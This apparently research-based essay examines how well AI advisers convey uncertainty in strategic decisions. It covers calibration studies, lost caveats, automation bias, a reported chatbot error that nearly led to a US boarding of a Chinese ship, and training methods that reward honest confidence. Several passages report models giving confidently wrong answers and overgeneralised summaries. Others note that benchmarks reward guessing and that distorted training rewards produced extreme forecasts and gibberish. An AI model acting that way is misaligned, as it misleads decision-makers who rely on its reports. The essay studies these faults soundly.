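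A leader's view is sometimes based on evidence the system has not seen, though. The minister may think the neighbour is bluffing because of a secret report. A fair test would use three versions of the request: one with no opinion, one with the minister's opinion alone, and one with both the opinion and the report. The forecast should be about the same in the first two and may change in the third. In the second, a good adviser might also ask the minister for the reason.

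### Missing context

An adviser also has to notice when it lacks a fact that the decision depends on. *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with what its author thought a good adviser would say. The assistants often gave a detailed analysis even when they could have recognised that they didn't know enough to make it useful.

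In one scenario, the head of an AI company asks whether to pause development after worrying signs in a new model, although rivals are rumoured to be continuing. The assistants mostly analysed the competition and recommended a course of action. They rarely asked whether one person should decide this alone, or pointed out that the head of a company is likely to overrate its safety culture. The author would have preferred an answer that questioned the rumours, suggested options between pausing and continuing, and asked what evidence would make the company stop.

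The note describes its conclusions as very tentative. It took a couple of days to write, covers four scenarios and relies on one person's judgment of what makes a good answer. It also says that too many questions are annoying, and recommends that an assistant simply answer when the question is clear and it has enough context. The examples are useful because they show a fault that an accuracy score would miss, but they don't show how common it is.

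Ozturk Birim and colleagues had models look for ambiguities in 30 business decisions, and people then supplied the missing details. The advice improved for strategic, tactical and operational decisions, and the largest gain was in how well it respected the manager's constraints. But the study does not show how often the models would stop and ask for details without being told to look for ambiguities.

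Multiple-choice benchmarks cannot measure this either, because they normally have no option for requesting information. The nuclear benchmark study added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, and models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of the others. All 14 such answers on arms control proposed conditional cooperation. The original options evidently left out responses the models would have given, but proposing a condition is different from asking for a missing fact.

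A paired test could measure this directly. One version of the minister's documents would state that the country already holds forty days of fuel, and the other would leave this out. The system should just answer when the figure is included, and when it is missing, ask for it or explain how the advice depends on it. Testers need both versions because a system that always asked about the stock would catch every omission but waste the minister's time when the figure was already in the documents.

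## What happens to uncertainty between the model and the decision-maker?

Analysts and officials handle a brief before the minister reads it, and each of them may shorten it, reword it or merge it with other material. A well-calibrated estimate can lose its caveats along the way. A mistake can also come to seem authoritative, as happened in the US military in 2026, when a chatbot's error nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

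### The report about the Chinese ship

That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes their article at length. Some of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that military planes were already in the air.

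*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting on the AI's role. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up this conclusion in the military's usual report format, which apparently made it look like conventional intelligence.

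The analyst either did not check the chatbot's identification or missed the error, and the report then spread through the military. Officials did not examine the evidence closely until just before the operation, when they found the mistake and stopped the boarding. If the chatbot expressed any doubt about the cargo, that doubt did not keep the report from circulating.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one source, and a boarding might have caused only a diplomatic dispute.

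Three senior Democratic senators have asked for investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They want professional standards that keep AI-generated errors out of every circulated intelligence report. No standard can do that, just as none has kept out human errors, but a rule about who must check a report before anyone acts on it could catch more errors. CNN found no such common rule. According to Schuler, military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying the output.

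The gap matters more as the number of users grows. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* cites a Pentagon memo that sets a goal of giving leading AI models to three million civilian and military staff, at all classification levels.

The senators also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated map data in an American strike on Minab, in Iran. The cause is disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans rather than AI. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Someone would have needed to verify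 the data in either case, because old data can mislead people as easily as software.

### What British officials wanted from AI-assisted intelligence

Hughes and colleagues had already studied how senior British officials respond to this kind of intelligence. Over seven months in 2023 and early 2024, they interviewed staff from intelligence and assessment bodies, held focus groups and took a group of senior officials through a simulated scenario.

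Decision-makers generally trusted AI more to identify events than to work out their causes. They would more readily believe an AI finding that the neighbour had loaded mines onto ships than a finding that the neighbour had done so to prepare a closure. They also trusted a finding more when it had support from a source that did not use AI and whose reasoning people could follow.

The preference for identification is reasonable when someone can check the result, for example by looking at the same photograph. It would have offered little protection in the case of the Chinese ship, where the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. Language models can also make an inference read like an observation. "The ship is carrying centrifuge parts" sounds like a report of something seen, even if a model inferred it from an ambiguous line in a manifest.

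Corroboration is a better safeguard, but only if the sources are independent. Suppose the minister initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the neighbour has loaded mines, and an AI system then reports that it has. The system detects 80% of real loadings and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where there is no loading. Its report raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%. A second report, from an independent source with the same error rates, would raise the probability to about 88%. If the second report repeats the first, the probability should stay at 47%, but a minister who doesn't know it is a repeat will be nearly twice as confident as the evidence justifies. A chatbot that blends public and classified material can cause the same error by making one inference appear to have two kinds of support.

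Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. The minister's page should make sense to a non-specialist, while staff with more expertise can ask for details of the system's performance and limitations. Experts would offer a short, optional briefing just before important meetings. A formal accreditation programme would set minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency and the recording of known biases. Each organisation would also test a system on its own problems. They also call for standard wording for AI-related caveats, and for guidance on when a brief should mention AI at all.

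Layers help a busy reader, but the decisive caveat may end up on a page nobody opens. Putting any doubt that could change the decision on the minister's page would reduce that risk. In the strait case, "this rests on a single source" belongs on that page, while the model's average error on last year's questions can go in a lower layer.

Optional briefings have a similar weakness, since the ministers who are most confident in the system may be the least likely to attend. Hughes and colleagues expect that decision-makers may stop needing briefings as they become more comfortable with AI-assisted intelligence. But comfort is a poor reason to stop briefings, because a minister can become comfortable with a system just by using it during a quiet year, when few of its errors would have had consequences.

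It is unclear from public information how far British agencies have adopted these proposals. In the United States, the trade publication ExecutiveBiz reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network, and that the CIA plans to give analysts AI "coworkers" for basic tasks such as drafting and editing. But in the ship case, drafting was the step that made a false claim look like a finished report.

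### How caveats disappear

Summaries leave things out, and caveats are often the easiest to cut because the main point still makes sense without them. The minister's brief could go through these versions with no obvious falsehood until the last one. The last column uses the earlier example, in which thirty more days of fuel cost 84 million and save 400 million if a closure lasts more than thirty days.

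| Version | Wording | Expected saving the minister would calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's brief | There is a 30% chance of closure, and a 62% chance that a closure would last more than thirty days. We have low confidence in the second figure because it rests on a single source. | 74.4 million |
| Department's summary | There is a 30% chance of closure, which would probably last more than thirty days. | 66 to 96 million, depending on the reading of "probably" |
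| Note for the minister's office | There is a 30% chance of a closure lasting more than thirty days. | 120 million |
| Spoken briefing | Expect a closure of more than thirty days. | 400 million |

The original brief supports a decision not to buy. By the third version, the purchase looks clearly worthwhile, although the chance of a long closure is still only 19%. The first summary left out the warning about the single source, so later readers don't know that it's worth asking for another.

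Even careful summarisers lose many caveats over several steps. If each summariser keeps a given caveat four times out of five, the caveat has about an even chance of surviving three summaries (0.8³ = 0.51).

Uncertainty can be lost when language models summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions broader than the source supported. An example is changing "the treatment helped patients in this trial" to "the treatment helps patients". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones. Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

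The study used models that are now old, and current ones may keep caveats better, although the newer models in the study tended to do worse than their predecessors. Scientific articles also differ from intelligence reports, which state their confidence in standard phrases that models might preserve more easily.

People distort messages too. In *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015), Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier had chains of ten people pass on information about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial chemical. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different between chains. Participants also adjusted the message to fit their existing beliefs about the risk. An official who expects the neighbour to back down may therefore keep the caveats that support that view and cut the others.

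*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that distortions built up when language models translated texts repeatedly, although more careful prompting reduced them. This is only indirect evidence about briefs, because translation, unlike summarising, is supposed to keep everything. A direct test would put known caveats into an intelligence report, have several people or models summarise it in turn, and count how many caveats remain after each step.

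News coverage of the Chinese ship is a small real example. Slashdot's headline presents the near-war as a fact, though the text below it attributes the claim to one of CNN's sources. In CNN's account, officials discovered the error in the analyst's report, but The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations analyst found it, which makes it appear that the person who made the mistake also caught it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) was also short but kept the attributions, so a text can be shortened without losing its caveats.

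One remedy is to store the probability estimate, the confidence rating and the reason for that rating in separate fields instead of in prose. A program could then copy them unchanged into every later version and block any summary that omits them. This would preserve the caveats the analyst recorded, but it would not add any the analyst missed.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that finished reports leave out the most important parts of an analyst's work, including the alternative explanations and the biases in the sources. It proposes that analysts use AI tools to record each step and give customers a searchable log instead of just a document. Such a log might have let officials trace the claim about the ship's cargo to a chatbot before planes took off. The minister would rarely open it, so its main readers would be reviewers, who need enough time and authority to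 stop a report.

### How people use the advice

Even if every caveat reaches the minister, the decision still depends on how much the minister trusts the advice. In experiments, people sometimes follow AI advice too readily and sometimes ignore it when they should not.

Forecasters generally seem to benefit from an AI assistant. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One group's assistant followed the methods of superforecasters, another's was deliberately overconfident and neglected base rates, and a control group had an older model that gave no numerical forecasts. The first two groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

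The similar results for good and bad assistants are harder to interpret. Participants may have filtered out the bad advice, or a flawed forecast from a strong model may still have been better than their own guess. One of the six questions had an unusually large effect on the results. Without it, the improvement was 41% for the superforecasting assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. That suggests the quality of advice matters, but the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data. The study gives a minister no reason to assume that people can recognise an overconfident assistant.

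In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which means following a machine when they should not. The bias levelled off among people who knew the most.

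This result complicates the British proposal to give decision-makers a basic briefing on AI. A short course could move a sceptical minister into the group that trusts AI too much. The experiment did not test this, because it trained no one and only compared people who already had different levels of knowledge. Even so, a course should include cases where a system gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and the organisers should test whether participants make better decisions afterwards, not whether they trust AI more.

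Telling people that an adviser had been extensively tested also affected how they used it. An official accreditation label could have a similar effect. This would be useful if the tests covered the minister's kind of question, but dangerous if the system was tested only on summarising documents and the minister then relied on it to predict a naval attack.

Adding a person does not reliably fix an AI adviser's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Most of the experiments predate current language models, and few participants had secret information, as a minister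 might. The finding is a reason to ask what the human reviewer knows or can check that the system cannot, because approval from someone who saw only the system's own summary offers little reassurance.

### When stating uncertainty helps

Stated doubt can change how people use AI advice. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers themselves, though they still accepted some wrong ones. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. If this carries over to official briefs, "we have low confidence" may work better than "the situation remains unclear".

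Readers can take confidence from features of the text unrelated to accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people models' answers to multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers to believe.

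A long, polished page on the neighbour's motives may therefore persuade the minister more than it should. Steyvers and colleagues tested a fix that adds words matching the system's confidence, but it depends on the system being more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Otherwise, the added words will only pass on its misplaced confidence.

Good caveats are especially valuable when people have time to check only some reports. Suppose an office receives 100 AI-assisted reports, of which 20 are wrong, and can check 30. If it chooses them at random, it will find about six of the wrong reports and miss about 14. If the system attaches caveats to 30 reports, including 15 of the wrong ones, the office can check those 30 and miss only five. If a summariser removes the caveats, the office has to choose at random again.

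A standard warning that "AI-generated content may contain errors" doesn't tell readers which reports to check when it appears on every report, so they learn to skip it and lose nothing by doing so. A caveat needs to vary with the evidence and, ideally, point to something the reader can do. For example, "Only one port source reports the mines; a satellite pass tomorrow could confirm this" gives a minister a reason to wait a day.

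### Delegation and speed

Intelligence officers disagree about how much of this work to hand over to AI, and how quickly. Several have set out their views in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal.

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a foreign cabinet meeting or inspect a missile themselves, so they rely on intelligence services to gather and interpret the information. On this description, an analyst who asks a chatbot to interpret a manifest is delegating the work again. A minister who trusts the analyst's judgment may not know that it came from a chatbot.

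*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026) is more sceptical of delegating analysis. Pfaff sees making sense of information as the core of an analyst's job, which includes weighing rival interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out disagreement. Pfaff also argues that AI cannot think, and notes that language models, if asked, will describe themselves as unable to generate new knowledge. A model's description of itself is weak evidence of its abilities. The concern about disagreement is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what AI can do. If a model reconciles two analysts' views into one smooth paragraph, the minister may never learn that the analysts disagreed about who controls the neighbour's navy.

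The journal has also published a case for going faster. Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, who have all worked on digital strategy at the CIA, argue in *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) that people and AI should share information in real time. Agencies traditionally collect information, analyse it and then distribute the results. Under this proposal, all three steps would happen simultaneously and adapt as events change. The minister would benefit because a brief that takes three days to clear could miss the neighbour's minelayers leaving port.

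*Judgment Under Tempo*, an essay by the US naval intelligence analyst Edmondson, warns that digital platforms reward speed and products that are easy to read. Over time, this makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to withhold judgment when they don't know enough. Edmondson adds that these pressures rarely cause an immediate error, so they are hard to notice. An office could meet every deadline for a year while its analysts gradually stopped writing "we do not know".

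Neither side offers experimental evidence, and the right speed depends on the decision. Suppose a report of mines would lead the minister to send warships, one such report in twenty is false, and acting on a false one costs 200 million on average. A half-day check that catches 80% of false reports saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 million, or 8 million. The check is worth making if the delay costs less than 8 million.

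When a delay would do more harm, the government can often start the reversible part of a response while analysts check the evidence. Warships can leave port and turn back if the report proves false, but the order to fire or to board a ship should wait for the check. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials examined the report when the planes were already flying and still had time to stop the boarding.

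## Can a model's calibration be improved?

Developers have cut calibration errors on forecasting questions by roughly a third to a half. Those questions mostly resolved within days, weeks or a few months, and the training used thousands of known outcomes. A ministry worried about a strait does not have that many outcomes to train on. The right correction also depends on whether a system is overconfident or too cautious, and researchers have found both faults.

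### Where miscalibration comes from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in existing text, which discourages misplaced confidence. If a model gives a 70% probability to the answers it rates most likely, but only 60% of them are right, it would predict the text better by lowering those probabilities, so training tends to remove the error.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that this training makes a "base model", which has had no other training, well calibrated. They measured confidence by sampling many answers and counting how often each meaning came up. Their explanation requires that the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. In their tests, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by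 step first.

Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This post-training often harms calibration. The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of five open models on about 22,000 factual questions, and measured confidence by the probabilities of an answer's tokens. The post-trained versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence.

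That increase is partly because post-trained models gave more high-confidence answers overall, including correct ones. A fairer measure is the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong. By this measure, the base models were well calibrated, with 3% to 4% wrong. After post-training, 11% to 26% were wrong.

One cause of miscalibration is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Post-trained models also seem to be overconfident in their own answers, which *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies as a basic source of their miscalibration. These models are less confident in the same answer when it appears to come from the user.

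Huang and colleagues tested fairly small models, and post-training does not always ruin calibration. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was well calibrated on the multiple-choice questions described earlier.

Forecasts can also be underconfident. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater whose forecasts stayed too close to 50%. A model might forecast 60% when the evidence justified 85%. The researchers suspect that post-training causes this underconfidence too. A ministry therefore can't assume that its system is overconfident about the strait just because similar models are overconfident about trivia.

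### Correcting forecasts afterwards

The cheapest remedy leaves the model alone and adjusts its numbers. The usual method, called logistic recalibration or Platt scaling, works on the log-odds of a forecast, ln(p / (1 − p)):

Corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

An analyst chooses *a* and *b* to best fit past forecasts with known outcomes. If *a* is above 1, the formula pushes forecasts away from 50%, which helps a system that is too cautious. If *a* is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%. The term *b* raises or lowers all the forecasts.

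The minister's 30% has log-odds of −0.85. With *b* at zero and *a* at 1.73, the value Alur and colleagues used, the corrected log-odds are −1.47, or a probability of 19%. If the system is overconfident and *a* should be 0.5, the corrected probability is 40%. Buying made sense above 25% in the first fuel example, so the purchase would be justified after the second correction but not the first.

Alur and colleagues' correction improved the Brier score on 498 ForecastBench questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They took the value of *a* from earlier theoretical work rather than fitting it to the test questions. The score was 0.1071 when they fitted the formula to other questions from the same benchmark, but 0.1104 when they fitted it to a different collection of questions, so about half the gain disappeared.

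*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports a larger gain of 0.016 for Metaculus bots on yes-or-no questions. But a system that is already well calibrated has little to gain. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports that correcting a strong system's forecasts raised its Brier Index only from 73.4 to 73.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

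Murphy also found that using one formula for every subject can make good forecasts of rare events worse. With *a* at 0.75, for example, a justified forecast of 2% becomes 5%. His solution was to fit a separate *b* for each source of questions, which requires enough outcomes from each source.

The formula cannot improve resolution because it keeps forecasts in the same order. If the system gives a quiet month a higher risk than a dangerous one, the corrected forecasts will too.

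### Averaging several forecasts

The same model can give different forecasts for the same question, partly because its searches turn up different documents. Averaging the forecasts reduces this noise. Suppose one run gives the strait a 10% chance of closing and another gives it 50%, so the averaged forecast is 30%. If the strait stays open, the two runs' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13, while the averaged forecast's squared error is 0.09. If it closes, the two runs' squared errors average 0.53, and the averaged forecast's is 0.49. Either way, the averaged forecast's squared error is 0.04 lower than the average for the two runs.

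In Alur and colleagues' tests, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Murphy's system also did better with five runs than with one.

Averaging can't remove an error that every run shares. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that taking the median of seven forecasts from one model improved its Brier score on Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.239, but its calibration error rose slightly, from 0.218 to 0.229. Huang and colleagues found a similar problem with factual questions. When they sampled ten new answers to each question that a post-trained model had got confidently wrong, the same false answer kept coming back in 68% of cases.

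### Scaffolds that search and combine

Cassi's system, which led the AI entries on ForecastBench in July 2026, shows how a forecasting scaffold works. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its main steps, which would apply to the strait like this:

1. A model splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the neighbour has moved mines, and writes search queries.
2. The system retrieves current information.
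3. It filters out material that is old or irrelevant.
4. Several models make forecasts.
5. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Tests of similar systems suggest that how a model gathers and records evidence affects its forecasts. After each search, Murphy's system updates a short record of its probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. Without market prices, it scored 69.4 on the Brier Index. The score fell by 4.6 points without web search, by 3.8 when the system sent all its searches at once instead of using each result to guide the next search, and by 3.0 without the running record.

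Alur and colleagues found that a model asked to combine ten forecasts did worse than a simple average because it gave too much weight to unusual forecasts. The model beat the average when it could run new searches to settle disagreements and changed the forecast only when it was highly confident.

Better searching mainly helps a system distinguish dangerous situations from quiet ones. These tests used overall accuracy scores, so they don't show how much of the gain, if any, came from calibration. A sophisticated scaffold also may not add much to a market price. Murphy found no significant difference between Cassi's forecasts and the price on market questions, which agrees with Dominus's analysis. Murphy's own system beat the price, but on past questions from two dates in late 2025, not in live competition.

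### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram that uses arrows to show which variables' probabilities depend on which other variables. It can help combine forecasts because the value of one clue may depend on another. For example, a forecaster who disagrees with everyone else is usually wrong, but may deserve more weight if they have an excellent record.

Martin tested such networks on nearly 700,000 human forecasts from the large American tournament. They used up to four inputs: how far a forecast was from the consensus, the forecast itself, the time left, and the forecaster's past accuracy. The networks did better than logistic regression, a standard statistical model, but worse than a weighted average that favoured accurate forecasters and those who updated often. One likely reason is that the networks had to sort continuous quantities into a few categories, which discarded information.

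Martin's average also included a correction, equivalent to the logistic formula with *a* at 1.5 and *b* at zero. His measure of success depends only on whether events that happened received higher forecasts than events that did not, so it does not measure which method was better calibrated. The correction cannot be why the average won, because it does not change the order of the forecasts.

### Rewarding honest confidence

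Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For mathematics and factual questions, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore scores as high as a well-founded answer, and a confident mistake scores no lower than an admission of doubt.

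Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and the probability *q* that it is right:

Reward = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% gives the model an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives it 0.20. Under the usual reward, both would give 0.60.

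An honest model's expected reward is the square of its chance of being right, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If the penalty were logarithmic, an honest model's expected reward would be −0.19 when it had a 50% chance of being right. It could raise that to zero by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

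Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on that task and six others:

| Training | Calibration error on the trained task | Average calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced accuracy on the trained task by only about one percentage point compared with the right-or-wrong reward, but *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that existing methods of training accuracy and calibration together noticeably reduce performance in mathematics. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) instead proposes another round of training on example answers after reinforcement learning, because learning to predict text tends to restore calibration.

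The table's last column matters most for strategy. The model was almost perfectly calibrated on the kind of question it was trained on, but its average error on unfamiliar tasks was still 21 percentage points.

### Training on real outcomes

Developers can train a forecasting model in the same way on past events. They show it only what people knew on a date before the event, ask for a probability, and use a proper scoring rule as the reward.

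In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. With seven forecasts combined, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190 and a calibration error of 0.062, compared with 0.215 and 0.089 for the original model. The market was still better, at 0.151 and 0.043.

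Training with a proper scoring rule did not prevent overconfidence when the training method distorted the rewards. A common algorithm compares several forecasts for the same question and divides their rewards by the spread of those rewards. This shrinks the unusually large penalties that discourage wild overconfidence. In one version trained this way, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, only 8% were that extreme, but some answers contained gibberish. Later penalties for gibberish reduced it but did not eliminate it.

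Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,120 examples generated from news, whose outcomes were known within days or weeks. On 293 Metaculus questions written by people, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and cut the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size without this training. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells this kind of training. In July, Lightning Rod Labs (2026) reported that one of its small models ranked fourth on ForecastBench.

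In both studies, the model received news instead of searching for it. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) included searching in the training. The model was trained on 2,113 Polymarket questions, each 7 to 90 days before the outcome. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it made fewer searches.

Afifi and colleagues emphasise that their small model scored slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256. But answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than either. The test was hard because it excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain and hid the market price from the models. Even so, the result shows that a model can become better calibrated without its forecasts becoming useful.

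One of their examples shows another weakness of rewarding only outcomes. The question, dated 11 June 2026, was whether President Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The trained model searched for the 2018 withdrawal from the nuclear deal and for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign, although the United States and Iran had gone to war in February 2026. It forecast a 20% chance of a meeting. No meeting took place, so the forecast scored well despite the poor research.

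### Matching hedges to confidence

Developers can also train models to choose words that reflect their confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* had three open models answer each training question ten times. For each answer, a program calculated the share of the other answers that did not contradict it and looked up a matching phrase, such as "likely" for a share between 55% and 70%. Another model added the phrase to the answer, and the original model trained on these rewritten answers.

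The study scores how well a model's words match its confidence, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. One model scored 0.52 normally, 0.58 when prompted to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model did almost as well on two other sets of questions. Training lowered its accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

A hedge that matches the model's confidence can still mislead if that confidence is wrong. If the model gives the same false answer ten times, this training teaches it to call the answer "certain". The study also tested short factual answers, not briefs in which one paragraph may contain several judgments.

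Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, adds up the probabilities a model gives to phrases with the same meaning, then uses test cases as an outside standard to convert the total into a calibrated probability. In experiments with two models, the phrase probabilities were more informative than the numerical estimates the models wrote. The phrase probabilities were mostly stable when Dixon reworded the evidence, but changing its order still affected the results. Dixon recommends using the estimates only for the kinds of case the tests covered, and otherwise asking for more evidence or a human review.

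### What carries over to strategy?

Averaging and searching are the easiest methods to transfer, because a ministry can use them without data on past outcomes. The squared error of the averaged forecast is never larger than the average squared error of the separate runs, whether the question is about next week's share prices or a war in ten years.

Statistical correction is riskier. Many short-term questions are about whether something will change within a month, and usually it doesn't. A formula fitted to them may lower every forecast. Change is more likely over six months or ten years, so the same adjustment could understate a real danger. Alur and colleagues lost about half the benefit when they moved between two collections of forecasting questions, and moving to long-term strategic questions could be harder.

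Training on outcomes needs far more cases than a ministry can collect. If the ministry asked 50 six-month questions every half-year, it would take 21 years to match Afifi and colleagues' 2,113 questions and 51 years to match the 5,120 examples in *Future-as-Label*. It could instead generate thousands of questions from old news about shipping and naval disputes. But if only 2% of them ended in a closure, 5,000 questions would include just 100 closures. Many of those might come from the same few crises, which would leave the model with even fewer independent examples to learn from.

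Until the ministry has a track record on similar questions, it has good reason to leave the averaged forecast uncorrected and check whether a plausible correction would change the decision. Correction could move the minister's 30% to 19% or 40%, which matters in the first fuel example. In the later example, where the options are a large, a small or a staged purchase, the small purchase has the best expected result at all three figures, so the minister can choose it without knowing which correction is right.

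## How could the calibration of strategic advice be tested?

Before a ministry can correct a system's forecasts, it needs a record of how accurate they have been on its own kind of question, and it will probably have to build that record itself. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found no shared benchmark for comparing such systems, and little research on how they support decisions. There are also few records of the accuracy of human forecasts to compare with. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are.

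The test should use real briefs, because quiz scores can be misleading. Palmieri and colleagues describe a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity in which GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. On another benchmark, models had to sort incoming reports, research them and write up the threat, as an analyst would. None did this to a standard that analysts would accept.

### Finding claims to score

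The Canadian study by Mandel and Barnes is the best precedent. They started with every judgment in the reports of fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa, and scored 39% of those judgments.

| Judgments | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts with no condition attached | 2,315 |
| Of these, forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Of these, forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
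| Of these, forecasts by one analyst with complete data | 1,514 |

Most of the judgments dropped at the first step were explanations of past or current events, and the rest were conditional forecasts. The forecasts without numbers used words such as "could" and "might". When a report repeated a forecast, Mandel and Barnes counted it once.

The minister's brief would lose claims in the same way:

| Claim in the strait brief | What the tester does with it |
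|---|---|
| There is a 30% chance of closure within six months. | Scores it after six months. |
| There is a 62% chance that a closure would last more than thirty days. | Scores it only if the strait closes. |
| The neighbour's navy has escaped political control. | Asks for a forecast that follows from it, such as whether the navy will hold an exercise that the president has publicly forbidden. |
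| The neighbour might lay mines. | Asks for a number, or records the claim as unscorable. |
| The small purchase is best if the chance of closure is 50% or less. | Checks the arithmetic, and later the value of the decision. |

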